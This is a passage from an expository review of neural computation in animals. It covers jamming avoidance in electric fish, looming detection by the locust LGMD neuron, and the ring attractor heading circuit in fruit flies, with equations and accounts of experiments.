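Heiligenberg (1980), in *The jamming avoidance response in the weakly electric fish*, studied the algorithm by combining behavioural experiments with recordings from neurons. This worked especially well because the response survives in an immobilised fish, so experimenters could record from a neuron while measuring the pacemaker's frequency, a single number that showed whether the fish was still solving the problem.

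Researchers also knew from the fish's behaviour what to look for. Since the fish needs timing differences between patches of skin and relates them to amplitude, they could look for neurons that compare patches and for the place where timing and amplitude signals meet. *The decoding of electrosensory systems* (2006) credits this one behaviour with allowing researchers to identify a chain of circuits from receptors to motor output.

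Behavioural experiments also ruled out a rival algorithm. The natural wave of *Eigenmannia* contains harmonics, weaker components at multiples of its main frequency. These make the swelling and fading slightly lopsided, and the pattern reverses in time when the frequency difference changes sign. In the 1970s, Henning Scheich and colleagues proposed that the fish detects this asymmetry. Kramer (2001), in *Signal Analysis in the Communication of a Weakly Electric Fish, Eigenmannia Virescens*, recounts that Heiligenberg's group replaced the fish's wave with a pure sine wave, which has no harmonics. The fish still shifted its frequency in the right direction, so harmonics are not necessary.

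The jamming avoidance response is arguably one of the best-understood vertebrate behaviours. Researchers have located most steps of the algorithm in the brain, and lesions to the output pathways cause the specific losses that the account predicts. According to Kramer, Heiligenberg considered it the first vertebrate behaviour to be understood completely, from receptors to motor output.

Kramer argues instead that timing alone is enough to find the sign, at least when the neighbour's wave is weak. T-type receptors are about 30 decibels more sensitive than P-type receptors, which is roughly a thirty-fold difference in wave strength. The weakest wave that causes a jamming avoidance response is also the weakest the fish can detect, so Kramer thinks P-type receptors cannot be contributing at that level. His argument is not decisive, because pooling signals across receptors makes the fish's timing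 much more precise than a single receptor's, and pooling might improve sensitivity to amplitude too.

His other evidence is that some young fish shifted their frequency even when a feedback device kept the artificial wave locked to their own at exactly the same frequency. Such a mixture has no beat and therefore no rotation to detect. The rotation algorithm can still be right for ordinary jamming, but it cannot explain these responses. Takizawa, Rose and Kawasaki noted in *Resolving competing theories for control of the jamming avoidance response* (1999) that the algorithm had been debated for more than two decades.

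Kramer also questions what the behaviour is for. Adult males hardly show it, adult females usually shift in only one direction, and only an unnaturally strong wave disrupts a fish's ability to locate objects. He suggests that the fish adjusts the beat to help it recognise the shape of the other fish's wave, which differs between males and females. In Marr's terms, this is a dispute about the computational theory, and it has persisted despite detailed knowledge of the hardware.

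### What the circuit account left out

Researchers knew the pathway but lacked a compact description of how the fish's frequency changes over time. In 2013, a group at Johns Hopkins University set out to provide one. This was difficult because the behaviour is unstable. As soon as the fish's frequency differs slightly from its neighbour's, the fish shifts it farther away, so the two frequencies never stay close long enough for careful measurement.

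The researchers solved this with a feedback loop in which a computer measured the fish's frequency and continuously adjusted an artificial neighbour to push the fish back. This let them hold five fish near their normal frequencies while testing how the fish responded to small changes. Close to the starting point, a simple linear model with a short delay fitted the responses.

To describe larger shifts, researchers held the frequency difference constant in two more fish and measured how far each fish shifted its frequency. In the resulting model, a sensory part drives the fish's frequency away from the neighbour's, and a motor part pulls it back towards its normal value. The frequency settles where the two balance.

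The model predicted how a fish would respond to an artificial neighbour that starts 30 Hz below it and slowly rises in frequency. The fish should raise its own frequency to stay above the neighbour, even after the neighbour has passed the fish's original frequency. Eventually the pull towards that original frequency becomes too strong, and the fish should suddenly drop below the neighbour. For one fish, the model put this jump at about 3.7 Hz above the original frequency, or about 2.2 Hz below it if the neighbour started above and slowly fell. Real fish did jump, although later than predicted when the neighbour's frequency was falling. Researchers had seen such reversals as early as 1963 but had no model that explained them.

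This model makes accurate predictions but barely assigns its parts to brain structures. The group suggested that the escape part lies in the sensory areas and the return part in the motor nuclei, but the model would be just as accurate if both were somewhere else.

Later research also changed the understanding of the circuit's function. *The decoding of electrosensory systems* describes how researchers re-examined it in relation to catching prey, social signalling and tracking objects. Many neurons in the pathway are not specialised for jamming. For example, single cells in the tectum, a midbrain area that receives signals from the torus, respond both to moving objects and to a neighbour's wave.

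A related knifefish, *Sternopygus*, does not shift its frequency to avoid jamming. Yet it can learn to distinguish higher from lower frequencies, and its brain contains sign-selective cells. Stimulating its nucleus electrosensorius does not change its frequency, so the fish seems to have the sensory computation without the link to the pacemaker. The computation probably served other purposes before some species began to use it for jamming avoidance.

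### The same algorithm in an African fish

*Gymnarchus*, an African fish, also avoids jamming by shifting its frequency up or down. It is only distantly related to *Eigenmannia*, and their ancestors evolved electric organs and electric senses independently. Kawasaki found that both fish still follow the same rules. They ignore the pacemaker, relate amplitude to timing, compare timing between areas of skin and combine the results across the body.

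However, *Eigenmannia* compares timing in the midbrain, whereas *Gymnarchus* does so one stage earlier, in the electrosensory lobe. Kawasaki and a colleague demonstrated this by placing *Gymnarchus* in a chamber that electrically isolated its head from its trunk. They shifted the timing of the wave at the head by 70 µs, back and forth once per second, and kept the wave at the trunk steady. A neuron in the lobe fired when the head's wave was early. When they shifted the trunk's wave instead and kept the head's steady, the same neuron fired when the trunk's wave was late. Its firing did not change with the shifts when both areas received the same ones, so it must have been responding to the difference in timing between them.

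The wiring within the two brain areas is very similar. In both fish, the comparing neurons receive one timing signal directly and another through giant cells with widely spreading axons. This arrangement apparently evolved twice. Knowing the algorithm would therefore have helped someone who had studied *Eigenmannia* predict what kind of neurons *Gymnarchus* has, but not where they are.

Related fish can also differ. The elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus*, which Kawasaki classifies in the same family as *Gymnarchus*, emits separate pulses instead of a continuous wave. Unlike *Gymnarchus*, it sends an internal copy of its electric command to its sensory areas.

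### A connectome for a circuit that learns

The elephantnose fish's pulses stimulate its own receptors and can mask weaker signals from outside. Its electrosensory lobe learns to predict and cancel this interference. Jamming avoidance is a different task, in which a fish works out a neighbour's frequency.

Physiologists established the basic mechanism decades ago by silencing the electric organ with a drug, so that the brain still issued the command for each pulse but no pulse followed. They then paired each command with an artificial stimulus. Over several minutes, neurons in the lobe responded less and less to the stimulus. When the experimenters removed it, the command alone produced the opposite response. For instance, it inhibited neurons that the stimulus had excited. The lobe had formed a "negative image" of the expected input, which it added to the real input to cancel it. This learning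 appears to depend on changes in the strength of the synapses that carry the predictive signals.

Some cells in the lobe change their synapses quickly and others slowly. After these experiments, still nobody knew why the circuit needed both or how they worked together. In September 2026, researchers published a connectome of the lobe in *Nature*. According to Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, it showed that the circuit always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. Salomon Muller, one of the lead authors, explains that random noise misleads the fast cells more easily, while the slow cells provide stability and help cancel consistent interference.

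Perks, Petkova and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, mapped both the connections that carry signals forward through the lobe and those that loop back. They built a model of the circuit, using earlier recordings to constrain how its cells behave. In the model, predictions form at several places in the network, and the circuit keeps them fast and accurate despite noise and changes in the fish's surroundings.

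Physiologists already knew that the lobe cancels predictable signals and that its cells learn at different speeds. The connectome completed their explanation by showing how those cells are connected. The proposed benefit of pairing fast and slow cells still needs to be tested in living fish. If Muller's explanation is right, disabling learning in the slow cells should leave the lobe able to adapt quickly but make its predictions less stable.

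## Multiplication in a single locust neuron

Jamming avoidance is spread over thousands of receptors and several brain areas, but a single cell seems to do much of the calculation when a locust detects an approaching object. This cell, the lobula giant movement detector (LGMD), is an identified neuron, meaning researchers can find the same cell in every locust. It collects signals from one entire eye and fires vigorously when something approaches on a collision course.

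Each LGMD spike triggers one spike in a second neuron, the descending contralateral movement detector (DCMD). The DCMD's thick axon crosses to the other side of the body and runs down the nerve cord to the centres that control jumping and flight. Researchers can therefore count the LGMD's spikes with an electrode on the nerve cord, outside the brain.

### Describing an approach with one number

Experimenters imitate an approaching object by showing the locust a looming stimulus, a dark square that expands on a screen. If an object comes straight at the eye at a steady speed, the growth of its image over time depends only on the ratio of its half-size to its speed. An object with a half-size of 6 cm that approaches at 2 metres per second has a ratio of 30 milliseconds. An object twice as large and twice as fast has the same ratio, so it produces the same expanding image.

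Let r be this ratio and T the time left before collision. The object's angular size is

θ = 2 arctan(r / T)

and each edge moves outwards at an angular speed of

ψ = r / (T² + r²)

Both grow slowly at first and then very quickly. The LGMD's firing rate also climbs, but it peaks and then falls, often before the collision. Nicholas Hatsopoulos, Fabrizio Gabbiani and Gilles Laurent proposed a simple description of this pattern in *Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron* (1995). They multiplied the edge speed by a function that shrinks exponentially as the object gets larger. Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999), in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, made the formula more general:

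firing rate = g(ψ × exp(−a × θ))

Here, a is a constant that differs between animals, g is any increasing function, and the firing rate depends on the speed and size a few tens of milliseconds earlier.

The product peaks when its logarithm, log ψ − aθ, stops rising. As the object approaches, log ψ rises at a rate of 2T / (T² + r²), and aθ rises at a rate of 2ar / (T² + r²). The first rate is higher until T falls to ar, when the two are equal. At that moment r / T is 1/a, so the object's angular size is

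θ = 2 arctan(1/a)

The ratio r has dropped out, so the peak always follows the same angular size, however large or fast the object is.

In one recorded neuron, a was 4.7, which gives an angle of 24°. For an object with a ratio of 30 ms, the image reaches this angle 4.7 × 30 = 141 ms before collision. Firing peaks after a 25 ms delay, about 116 ms before collision. The peak comes only 22 ms before collision if the ratio is 10 ms, and just after collision if it is 5 ms.

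Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent found this pattern in recordings from 15 locusts. The peak time increased almost perfectly linearly with the ratio, and the slope gave the value of a for each animal. The angles ranged from 15° to 40° and the delays from 15 to 35 ms. Lowering the contrast of the square reduced the number of spikes but did not change the peak time. Warming the locust by about 10°C did not change the peak time either.

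The formula fitted the rest of the response less well. The best shape for g changed with the object's ratio, and at ratios of 5 and 10 ms the formula failed to fit the full time course in any of the 15 neurons. The timing of the peak also cannot show that the neuron multiplies, because g can be any increasing function. If g were a logarithm, the output would be log ψ − aθ, a subtraction that peaks at exactly the same moment as the product.

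### How a neuron could multiply by adding

Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, and a neuron could use this to multiply. Excitation would raise its voltage in proportion to the logarithm of edge speed, inhibition would lower the voltage in proportion to size, and the firing rate would grow exponentially with the resulting voltage. Doubling the speed would then always add the same amount to the voltage, and because of the exponential, this would double the firing rate however strong the inhibition was. This differs from the fly's T4 cell, where lifting inhibition multiplies the effect of excitation.

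The LGMD's anatomy suits this scheme. Its largest set of dendrites forms a broad fan that receives excitation from moving edges, with the inputs arranged as a map of the visual scene. Two smaller sets receive feed-forward inhibition, which grows with the object's size. But the excitatory pathways also inhibit one another before they reach the LGMD. If this lateral inhibition shaped the response, rather than the feed-forward inhibition, the important interaction would happen upstream of the LGMD.

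Gabbiani's group separated the two kinds of inhibition in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming* (2002). To activate mainly lateral inhibition, they showed the approaching square against stripes that flowed slowly outwards. The neuron fired fewer spikes early in the approach, but the stripes made almost no difference once the square exceeded about 24°. To activate feed-forward inhibition, they made the stripes appear suddenly and flow quickly for 50 ms near the end of the approach. The neuron stopped firing about 40 ms later, even if it had been firing strongly.

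They also injected picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibitory chloride channels, near the two smaller sets of dendrites. The peak firing rate nearly doubled and came later, and the response lasted longer. On average, the drug began to affect firing when the square reached 23°, about the size at which lateral inhibition had lost its influence. The two sizes match only loosely, because their standard deviations were 19° and 12°. The argument also depends on picrotoxin sparing lateral inhibition. Researchers thought lateral inhibition used a different transmitter, but they had not confirmed this.

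Together these experiments are good evidence that the inhibition that ends the response acts on the LGMD. They are much weaker evidence that the neuron multiplies, because almost any inhibition that grows with size would cut the response short.

The exponential step was easier to test directly. The researchers recorded the voltage near where spikes start and compared it with the firing rate. In seven of ten neurons, the cube of the voltage fit the firing rate better than an exponential did. The two curves are similar over the range the neuron uses, but an exponential multiplies the firing rate by the same factor for every 4 millivolts added, while a cube multiplies it by 8 from 4 to 8 millivolts and by only 3.4 from 8 to 12. So the neuron multiplies approximately at best, unless some of the exponentiation happens elsewhere in the cell.

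### Where the logarithm might come from

The logarithm still had to be explained. Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2004), in *Multiplication and stimulus invariance in a looming-sensitive neuron*, noted that it could arise before the LGMD, since the responses of some motion detectors already grow roughly with the logarithm of speed. Jones and Gabbiani (2012), in *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree*, instead traced it to the LGMD's own dendrites.

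They estimated the input that thousands of facets would deliver during an approach, using recordings from photoreceptors, the next cells in the pathway and the LGMD itself while light changed over a single facet of the eye. They then fed this estimate into a detailed simulation of the LGMD. The excitatory input grew faster than edge speed, roughly as speed to the power of two or three, rather than logarithmically. In the simulated dendrites, however, the voltage grew approximately with the logarithm of the excitation.

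The compression occurs because an excitatory synapse pulls the voltage towards a fixed level, so each additional open channel has less effect as the voltage nears that level. In the simplified cell used earlier for the fly, this compression resembles a logarithm. Without inhibition, excitations of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 raise the cell's voltage by 20, 30, 40 and 48 millivolts. Each doubling adds about the same amount until the voltage gets close to its 60-millivolt ceiling. The scheme still works when the input rises with the square of speed, because the logarithm of speed squared is twice the logarithm of speed.

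The simulation supports the inhibitory half of the scheme less strongly. Jones and Gabbiani assumed that inhibition follows the area the object covers, and they set its strength so that the peaks came at the right times. The simulated peaks are therefore not independent evidence for the subtraction. The simulation also had no lateral inhibition and no voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrites. Its firing rate rose with voltage to the power of about 1.6, well below the power of 3 seen in real neurons.

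### The case for the network

Claire Rind, who had studied the LGMD's response to approaching objects since the early 1990s, gave a larger role to the circuit that supplies the neuron's input. In a model that she and David Bramwell published in 1996, excitation races against lateral inhibition. When an edge crosses the eye slowly, inhibition spreads to neighbouring pathways in time to weaken their signals. The edges of an approaching object speed up and eventually outrun the inhibition, so excitation builds.

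Rind and her colleagues also argued that the early peak was an artefact. A screen shows a series of still images, and late in an approach the edge jumps so far between them that the locust's motion detectors might stop responding. If so, the peak should come when the jumps reach about 3°. Gabbiani and colleagues responded by using a faster screen, on which the jumps averaged only 0.6° when the image of an object with a ratio of 25 ms reached the critical angle. Cutting the refresh rate from 200 to 67 images per second also did not consistently shift the peak in five locusts. The reply is convincing for slower approaches, though some laboratories still reported firing that kept rising after the image stopped expanding.

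Rind, Wernitznig and colleagues (2016), in *Two identified looming detectors in the locust*, later used serial block-face electron microscopy to estimate that the LGMD receives 131,000 excitatory synapses. Wherever an input fibre contacts the LGMD, that fibre and a neighbouring input fibre also connect to each other. In a simulation, these connections made the LGMD more selective for approaching objects over passing ones, especially early in the approach.

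That timing fits the 2002 experiments, in which lateral inhibition also mattered early, so the two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. But Rind and colleagues assumed that the sideways synapses are inhibitory, which the images could not show. In 2018, Ying Zhu and colleagues in Gabbiani's laboratory reported that some interactions between the inputs are excitatory.

Bermúdez i Badia, Bernardet and Verschure (2010) posed a stronger challenge to multiplication inside the LGMD in *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*. They built a network of simple units that add their inputs and apply a threshold. Each unit that excites the model LGMD collects signals from edge detectors a fixed distance away on every side, so it responds most when an object's outline falls at that distance. The wiring therefore sets the preferred angle, and no unit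 calculates speed or size. The model's firing nevertheless correlated at 0.98 with the product formula, and its peak time rose in line with the object's ratio, as in the locust. The model also includes feed-forward inhibition, so the picrotoxin result does not rule it out.

Keil (2011), in *Emergence of Multiplication in a Biophysical Model of a Wide-Field Visual Neuron*, accepted that the interaction takes place in the LGMD but questioned the logarithm and the exponential. In his model, size-dependent inhibition divides the response to speed:

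voltage ∝ ψ / (leak + ψ + inhibition)

This is the equation for shunting inhibition in the fly, with inhibition growing as a power of size, typically the cube. Keil fitted his equation and the product formula to about 30 published recordings, and both fit about equally well. In *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties*, Keil (2015) later used a model to show that the power law might come from pooling many noisy inputs that each have a threshold.

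### Telling a multiplier from a good fit

Three different mechanisms can therefore reproduce the same recordings, which suggests that responses to this stimulus are too easy to fit. During a steady approach, speed and size rise together along a path set by a single number, so the recordings cover only a few of the possible combinations of the two. Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues found that even a weighted sum of the raw pixels could reproduce the response to an approaching object, although it failed for a receding one.

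They suggested a square whose edges move at a constant angular speed. The speed term then stays fixed while the size term shrinks, so the product formula predicts that firing is highest at the start and then falls. Their network predicts a peak at the preferred angle. The 1995 experiments had already included such a stimulus, and the neuron's firing rose quickly, peaked and fell more slowly. This does not settle the question, because any neuron takes a moment to start firing, and Keil could fit both his equation and the product formula to these recordings.

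A better test would vary speed and size separately, as Peña and Konishi varied the two cues in the owl. If a is 4.7, doubling the edge speed should offset an increase of about 8.5° in the object's size, regardless of its starting size or the shape of g. In Keil's equation with cubed inhibition, the increase needed depends on the starting size. When inhibition is much stronger than the leak, this increase is about a quarter of the starting size, or 5° for an object of 20° and 10° for one of 40°.

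Passing this test would show that the neuron's output follows the formula, but not where the calculation happens. To find that out, researchers would need to measure the signals the input fibres deliver and compare them with the voltage in the dendrites. Jones and Gabbiani considered measuring those signals technically out of reach in 2012.

Another useful test would be to weaken the inhibition by a known amount. If a drug halved a from 4.7 to 2.35, the critical angle should rise from 24° to 46°, and the peak for an object with a ratio of 30 ms should move from 116 to about 46 ms before collision. Picrotoxin did delay the peak, but every model in which inhibition ends the response predicts some delay, so only the size of the delay could distinguish between these models.

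The link to behaviour is also incomplete. Immobilised locusts flex their hind legs, apparently to prepare for a jump, about 20 ms after the LGMD's peak. But cutting the nerve cord that carries the DCMD's signal made this movement more variable without abolishing it, so other neurons must help trigger it.

More recent work suggests that the formula leaves out part of what the LGMD computes. In *Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection*, Dewell, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied the same neuron in a grasshopper. Signals from darkening parts of the scene reach the outer dendrites in an orderly map, so neighbouring parts of a dark object excite neighbouring patches of dendrite. Voltage-sensitive channels there help the neuron distinguish a coherent expanding shape from scattered patches that darken in the same way. Signals from brightening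 parts arrive without this order, and the neuron cannot make the same distinction for white objects. An account based only on angular size and speed cannot explain that difference, and neither can a simulation whose dendrites lack these channels.

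## The ring attractor in the fly's heading system

A fly's sense of its heading has to outlast the signals that set it, unlike the response of a locust's LGMD, which depends on the image on the eye at that moment. In the dark, a fly can track its heading only by adding up its turns, and when it stands still it has to remember the total. The theory of how neurons could do this came from research on rats, and the best evidence for it came from studies of flies about twenty years later.

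### How a network can store an angle

An attractor is a state that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. In a network of neurons, it is a pattern of activity sustained by the connections between the neurons. Storing an angle requires a continuous range of such patterns, which in a ring attractor form a circle. They are like the positions of a marble that can rest anywhere in a circular groove. If the marble is pushed up the side, it rolls back, but if it is pushed along the groove, it stays in its new place.

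To build such a network, give each neuron a preferred heading, θ. Let neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another, and let every neuron also inhibit all the others. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use this equation for neuron j:

τ × dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) × Σ_k [J_I + J_E × cos(θ_j − θ_k)] × r_k + c

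Here h_j is the neuron's total input, N is the number of neurons and c is a constant input to all of them. The firing rate r_k of neuron k equals its input h_k when that is positive and is zero otherwise. J_E sets the strength of the local excitation, and J_I, which is negative, sets the strength of the broad inhibition. The term −h_j is a leak, which makes activity decay with time constant τ if no other input sustains it.

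Suppose all the neurons are equally active, and by chance those preferring headings near 90° become slightly more active than the rest. The cosine term feeds this difference back to the neurons multiplied by J_E/2, while the leak subtracts the difference itself, so the difference grows if J_E is greater than 2. The inhibition grows with the total activity and silences the neurons whose preferred headings are far from 90°, leaving a single group of active neighbours called a bump.

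The bump persists without any signal about heading because its neurons excite one another enough to make up for the leak. In a very large ring, it can rest at any angle because the connection between two neurons depends only on the difference between their preferred headings. A bump that is stable at 90° is therefore equally stable at 91°.

Moving the bump requires a second set of connections, whose strength is proportional to sin(θ_j − θ_k) and to the animal's turning speed. They increase the input to neurons just ahead of the bump and reduce it to neurons just behind, so the bump slides forward while the animal turns and stops when the animal stops. If the bump's speed is proportional to the turning speed, its position is a running total of the turns.

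Theorists developed this scheme to explain head-direction cells, which researchers described in rats in 1990. Each of these cells fires when the rat's head points in a particular direction, even in darkness. Bruce McNaughton's group proposed a ring model in 1995, and others soon published similar ones. Such a ring was hard to look for because its neurons only have to connect as if they lay in a circle, wherever they actually are. According to Singer's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, the evidence from rodents was still indirect more than two decades later, and nobody knew for certain where in the rat's brain the ring's cells might be.

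### A bump in the fly's brain

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, fixed a fly's head in place and let the fly walk on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen whose image rotated as the fly turned. They used calcium imaging to record activity in what are now called EPG neurons, whose dendrites fill the 16 wedges of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain. When the screen showed one bright stripe, a single bump of activity, about 82° wide and present in all 15 flies, travelled around the doughnut as the fly turned.

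The doughnut shape and its moving bump closely resemble the theory but are weak evidence for it, because a simple map of the visual scene, wrapped around the doughnut, would also produce a bump that followed the stripe. Seelig and Jayaraman ruled this out by showing flies scenes with many features. A map should have been active in several places at once, but they still saw one bump of about the same width. Two identical stripes also produced only one bump, usually locked to one of the stripes. The angle between the bump and the stripe varied from fly to fly, so no wedge represented a fixed part of the view.

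The bump combined visual information with information about the fly's own turns. When the experimenters abruptly moved the stripe by 60° or 120°, the bump generally moved to match, although the fly had not turned. In tests of eleven flies walking in complete darkness, eight of them with their eyes painted black, the bump followed the fly's turns, except for very small or slow ones. Errors built up over time because nothing corrected the running total.

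The flies in the dark also paused 499 times, for 6.7 seconds on average. After a pause, the bump was usually close to where it had been, sometimes after more than 30 seconds. The change averaged about 1°, so the bump did not drift consistently in one direction. But the standard deviation was about 44°, so the memory was often noticeably wrong after a single pause.

A motionless fly in the dark has neither a landmark nor a turn to set the bump's position, so this persistence is evidence about dynamics that anatomy could not have supplied. It does not show that connections between neurons hold the bump in place, because, as Seelig and Jayaraman pointed out, each neuron might keep itself active through its own internal mechanisms. At that time, nobody knew how EPG neurons were connected. During some pauses the calcium signal became very weak, yet the bump reappeared in the expected wedges when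 the fly moved again. The neurons may have kept firing at a low rate, or something inside the cells may have stored the heading.

### Making two bumps compete

A ring attractor can hold only one bump of activity at a time, because two bumps inhibit each other. If each neuron stored its activity independently, two bumps could coexist. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* by using light to create a second bump in flies that already had one. Singer reports that the artificial bump extinguished the original. This is the clearest experimental evidence of ring attractor dynamics in this circuit, because it shows the competition that keeps the fly from representing two headings at once.

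The same method distinguished between two versions of the theory. In one version, each neuron inhibits all the others equally. In the other, connections follow a cosine rule, so each neuron most strongly inhibits those on the opposite side of the ring. Under the cosine rule, replacing a bump should take more laser power when the new bump is 180° away than 90° away. Kim and colleagues found that the same power was enough at both distances, which points to uniform inhibition.

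The equation above follows the cosine rule, so it is at best a simplification of the fly's ring. Theorists often use it because its mathematics is easier. Noorman and colleagues found in simulations that rings with other connection patterns can store and update headings in the same way.

### How a turn moves the bump

EPG neurons send their output to the protocerebral bridge, a structure shaped like a bicycle's handlebars. There, the single bump in the ellipsoid body becomes two, one in each half of the bridge. A second class of neurons, the PEN neurons, carries signals back to the ellipsoid body with a shift of one tile, which is an eighth of the doughnut, or 45°. Seen from behind the fly, PEN neurons from the right half of the bridge end one tile anticlockwise of the EPG neurons that drive them, and those from the left half end one tile clockwise.

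| Cell type | Path | Effect on its targets | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Ellipsoid body to bridge | Excites | Carries the bump |
| PEN | Bridge to ellipsoid body, shifted by one tile | Excites | Moves the bump |
| Delta7 | From place to place within the bridge | Inhibits | Helps keep the bump single and in shape |
| Ring neurons | Sensory pathways to ellipsoid body | Inhibits | Tie the bump to landmarks, and may supply broad inhibition |

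Green (2017), in *A Neuronal Circuit Architecture for Angular Integration in Drosophila*, traces a right turn through the two excitatory classes. With the inhibitory classes added, the sequence is as follows:

1. The bump is in tile 5 of the ellipsoid body. EPG neurons there excite the matching PEN neurons in both halves of the bridge.
2. The fly turns right. Signals about its movement make the PEN neurons in the right half more active and those in the left half less active.
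3. The more active PEN neurons end in tile 4, so they excite the EPG neurons there.
4. Inhibition from Delta7 and ring neurons keeps the total activity in check. Tile 5 loses out as tile 4 gains, so the bump moves instead of spreading.
5. The EPG neurons in tile 4 now excite the next PEN neurons along the bridge. If the fly is still turning, the cycle repeats.

A faster turn makes activity in the two halves of the bridge more unequal, which moves the bump faster. The bump moves anticlockwise when the fly turns clockwise, much as a compass needle swings left relative to a person who turns right. Ring neurons also correct the bump's position if a landmark is visible.

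In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017), Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues tested the key step by imaging PEN neurons in the noduli, a pair of small structures where signals from the two halves of the bridge are easy to tell apart. In ten flies walking in the dark, the difference in signal between the two sides correlated with turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65. They also recorded spikes from 12 individual PEN neurons, which fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in one direction than in the other. Each neuron fired more during turns toward the side its cell body was on. Most of the PEN neurons they tested for heading were also tuned to it, as step 1 requires.

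Cells that receive the compass signal without helping to produce it could also show correlations like these. Both groups therefore blocked PEN neurons, using a mutation that stops chosen neurons from transmitting when the fly is warm. The bump then no longer tracked the fly's turns properly in the dark. When a bar was visible, the bump still followed it in two of the three fly lines that Green's group tested, and the group suspected that the manipulation in the third line also affected other neurons. The account predicts this selective failure, since information about landmarks reaches the ring by another route. Green's group also excited PEN neurons artificially, and the bump shifted in the expected direction.

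Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, studied the same step theoretically by calculating how much input a model ring of 25 neurons needs to change its activity in various ways. Sliding the bump took far less input than the other changes, and the best way to do it was to add input ahead of the bump and remove it from behind, much as the two sets of PEN neurons do. This match with the PEN neurons is informative, but the small amount of input needed is less so, because the model was already a ring attractor, in which a bump slides easily by design.

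The 1990s models anticipated the shifted connections well, but they missed several features of the fly's circuit. PEN neurons come in two subtypes. Green found that one subtype's activity leads the moving EPG bump while the other's trails it, and he suggests that the two play opposing roles at the start and end of a turn. The compass also lags behind the fly's movements. PEN neurons fired about 120 milliseconds after the peak of a turn in recordings by Turner-Evans and colleagues, and *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* reports that the EPG bump lags the fly's heading by about 200 milliseconds.

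The models also did not explain how a landmark becomes linked to a particular position on the ring, given that the angle between the bump and the stripe differs between flies. A likely explanation is that experience can change the strength of the synapses from ring neurons onto EPG neurons. Because ring neurons are inhibitory, the bump would move to where the synapses from the ring neurons that respond to the landmark are weakest.

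### What electron microscopy added

The 2017 accounts relied on light microscopes, which show where neurons' branches overlap but not whether they form synapses. *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, which compares model compasses of the fly and the locust, explicitly states the usual assumption that neurons with overlapping branches connect. Models built on this assumption, such as the one of the whole bridge in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, could produce a convincing bump of activity, but they could not establish that the fly has those connections.

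In 2020, Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues traced a small set of the compass neurons in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse and colleagues, 2021) then described the entire central complex, a region of about 3,000 neurons that contains the ellipsoid body and the bridge. The connectome came from a single five-day-old female.

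The map confirmed that EPG and PEN neurons belong to a recurrent loop and included connections that the simple account leaves out. Another class, the PEG neurons, also connects the bridge to the ellipsoid body. EPG neurons also connect to the bridge's interneurons, whose wiring suggests that they keep the bump's shape close to a sine wave before other cells receive it.

A ring attractor needs the same connections all the way round, because any irregularity makes some headings more stable than others. Hulse and colleagues found that the wiring between the main cell types was consistent around the ellipsoid body and along the bridge. Unlike a ring, the bridge has two ends. Two other classes of neuron, which are missing from the early diagrams, connect only at the edges of the network and may close the gap.

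This is evidence of ring-shaped wiring, which does not guarantee ring attractor dynamics. With the same connections, every bump would fade if excitation were weak, and the bump would drift to a few favoured headings if excitation were uneven. The map does not measure the strength of the synapses, and it omits connections made by neuropeptides, signalling molecules common in this region.

It is also unclear which cells provide the broad inhibition. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares four simulations based on the connectome, two with inhibition from Delta7 neurons and two with inhibition from ring neurons. When the simulated fly kept facing one way in darkness, the bump strayed from its starting position by about 3° and 8° in the Delta7 versions and by about 23° in both ring neuron versions. This makes Delta7 neurons the better candidate for holding a heading in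 the dark, but the result depends on how the modellers set the synaptic strengths, and a real fly could use both types.

### Why so small a ring should fail

Theorists had assumed that an accurate ring attractor needs many neurons. The fly's has only 8 or 16 distinct positions, depending on how one counts. In a ring that small, a bump of activity centred on one neuron is not equivalent to a bump centred between two, and usually only one of them is stable. The bump then drifts to the nearest stable position.

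Noorman and colleagues list three faults that the fly's compass should therefore have. The bump should drift to preferred angles when the fly stops, stay still during slow turns, and move at an uneven speed during faster ones. They looked for these faults in ten flies that walked in darkness for up to 100 minutes each. They found no sign that the bump favoured 8 or 16 angles, and in several flies it moved smoothly even during slow turns.

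That differs from the missed slow turns Seelig and Jayaraman reported in 2015. The method may explain the difference, since a tethered fly has to push a ball heavier than itself, and calcium signals lag behind the neurons' activity. The newer experiments are better evidence because they tested specifically for faults that repeat around the ring.

Marcella Noorman first tried to prove that so small a ring could not work without extra cell types or special properties of the cells, according to Janelia's *Small brains can accomplish big things, according to new theoretical research* (2024). She could not prove it, and went on to show that a small ring can work perfectly if the local excitation has exactly the right strength. In the equation above, the right values of J_E are given by

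1/J_E = 1/4 + (1/2N) × [m + sin(2πm/N) / sin(2π/N)]

where m is the number of active neurons minus N/2. The number of active neurons can be anything from 2 to N − 2, so a ring of N neurons has N − 3 correct settings. For eight neurons they are about 27.3, 8, 4, 2.7 and 2.2.

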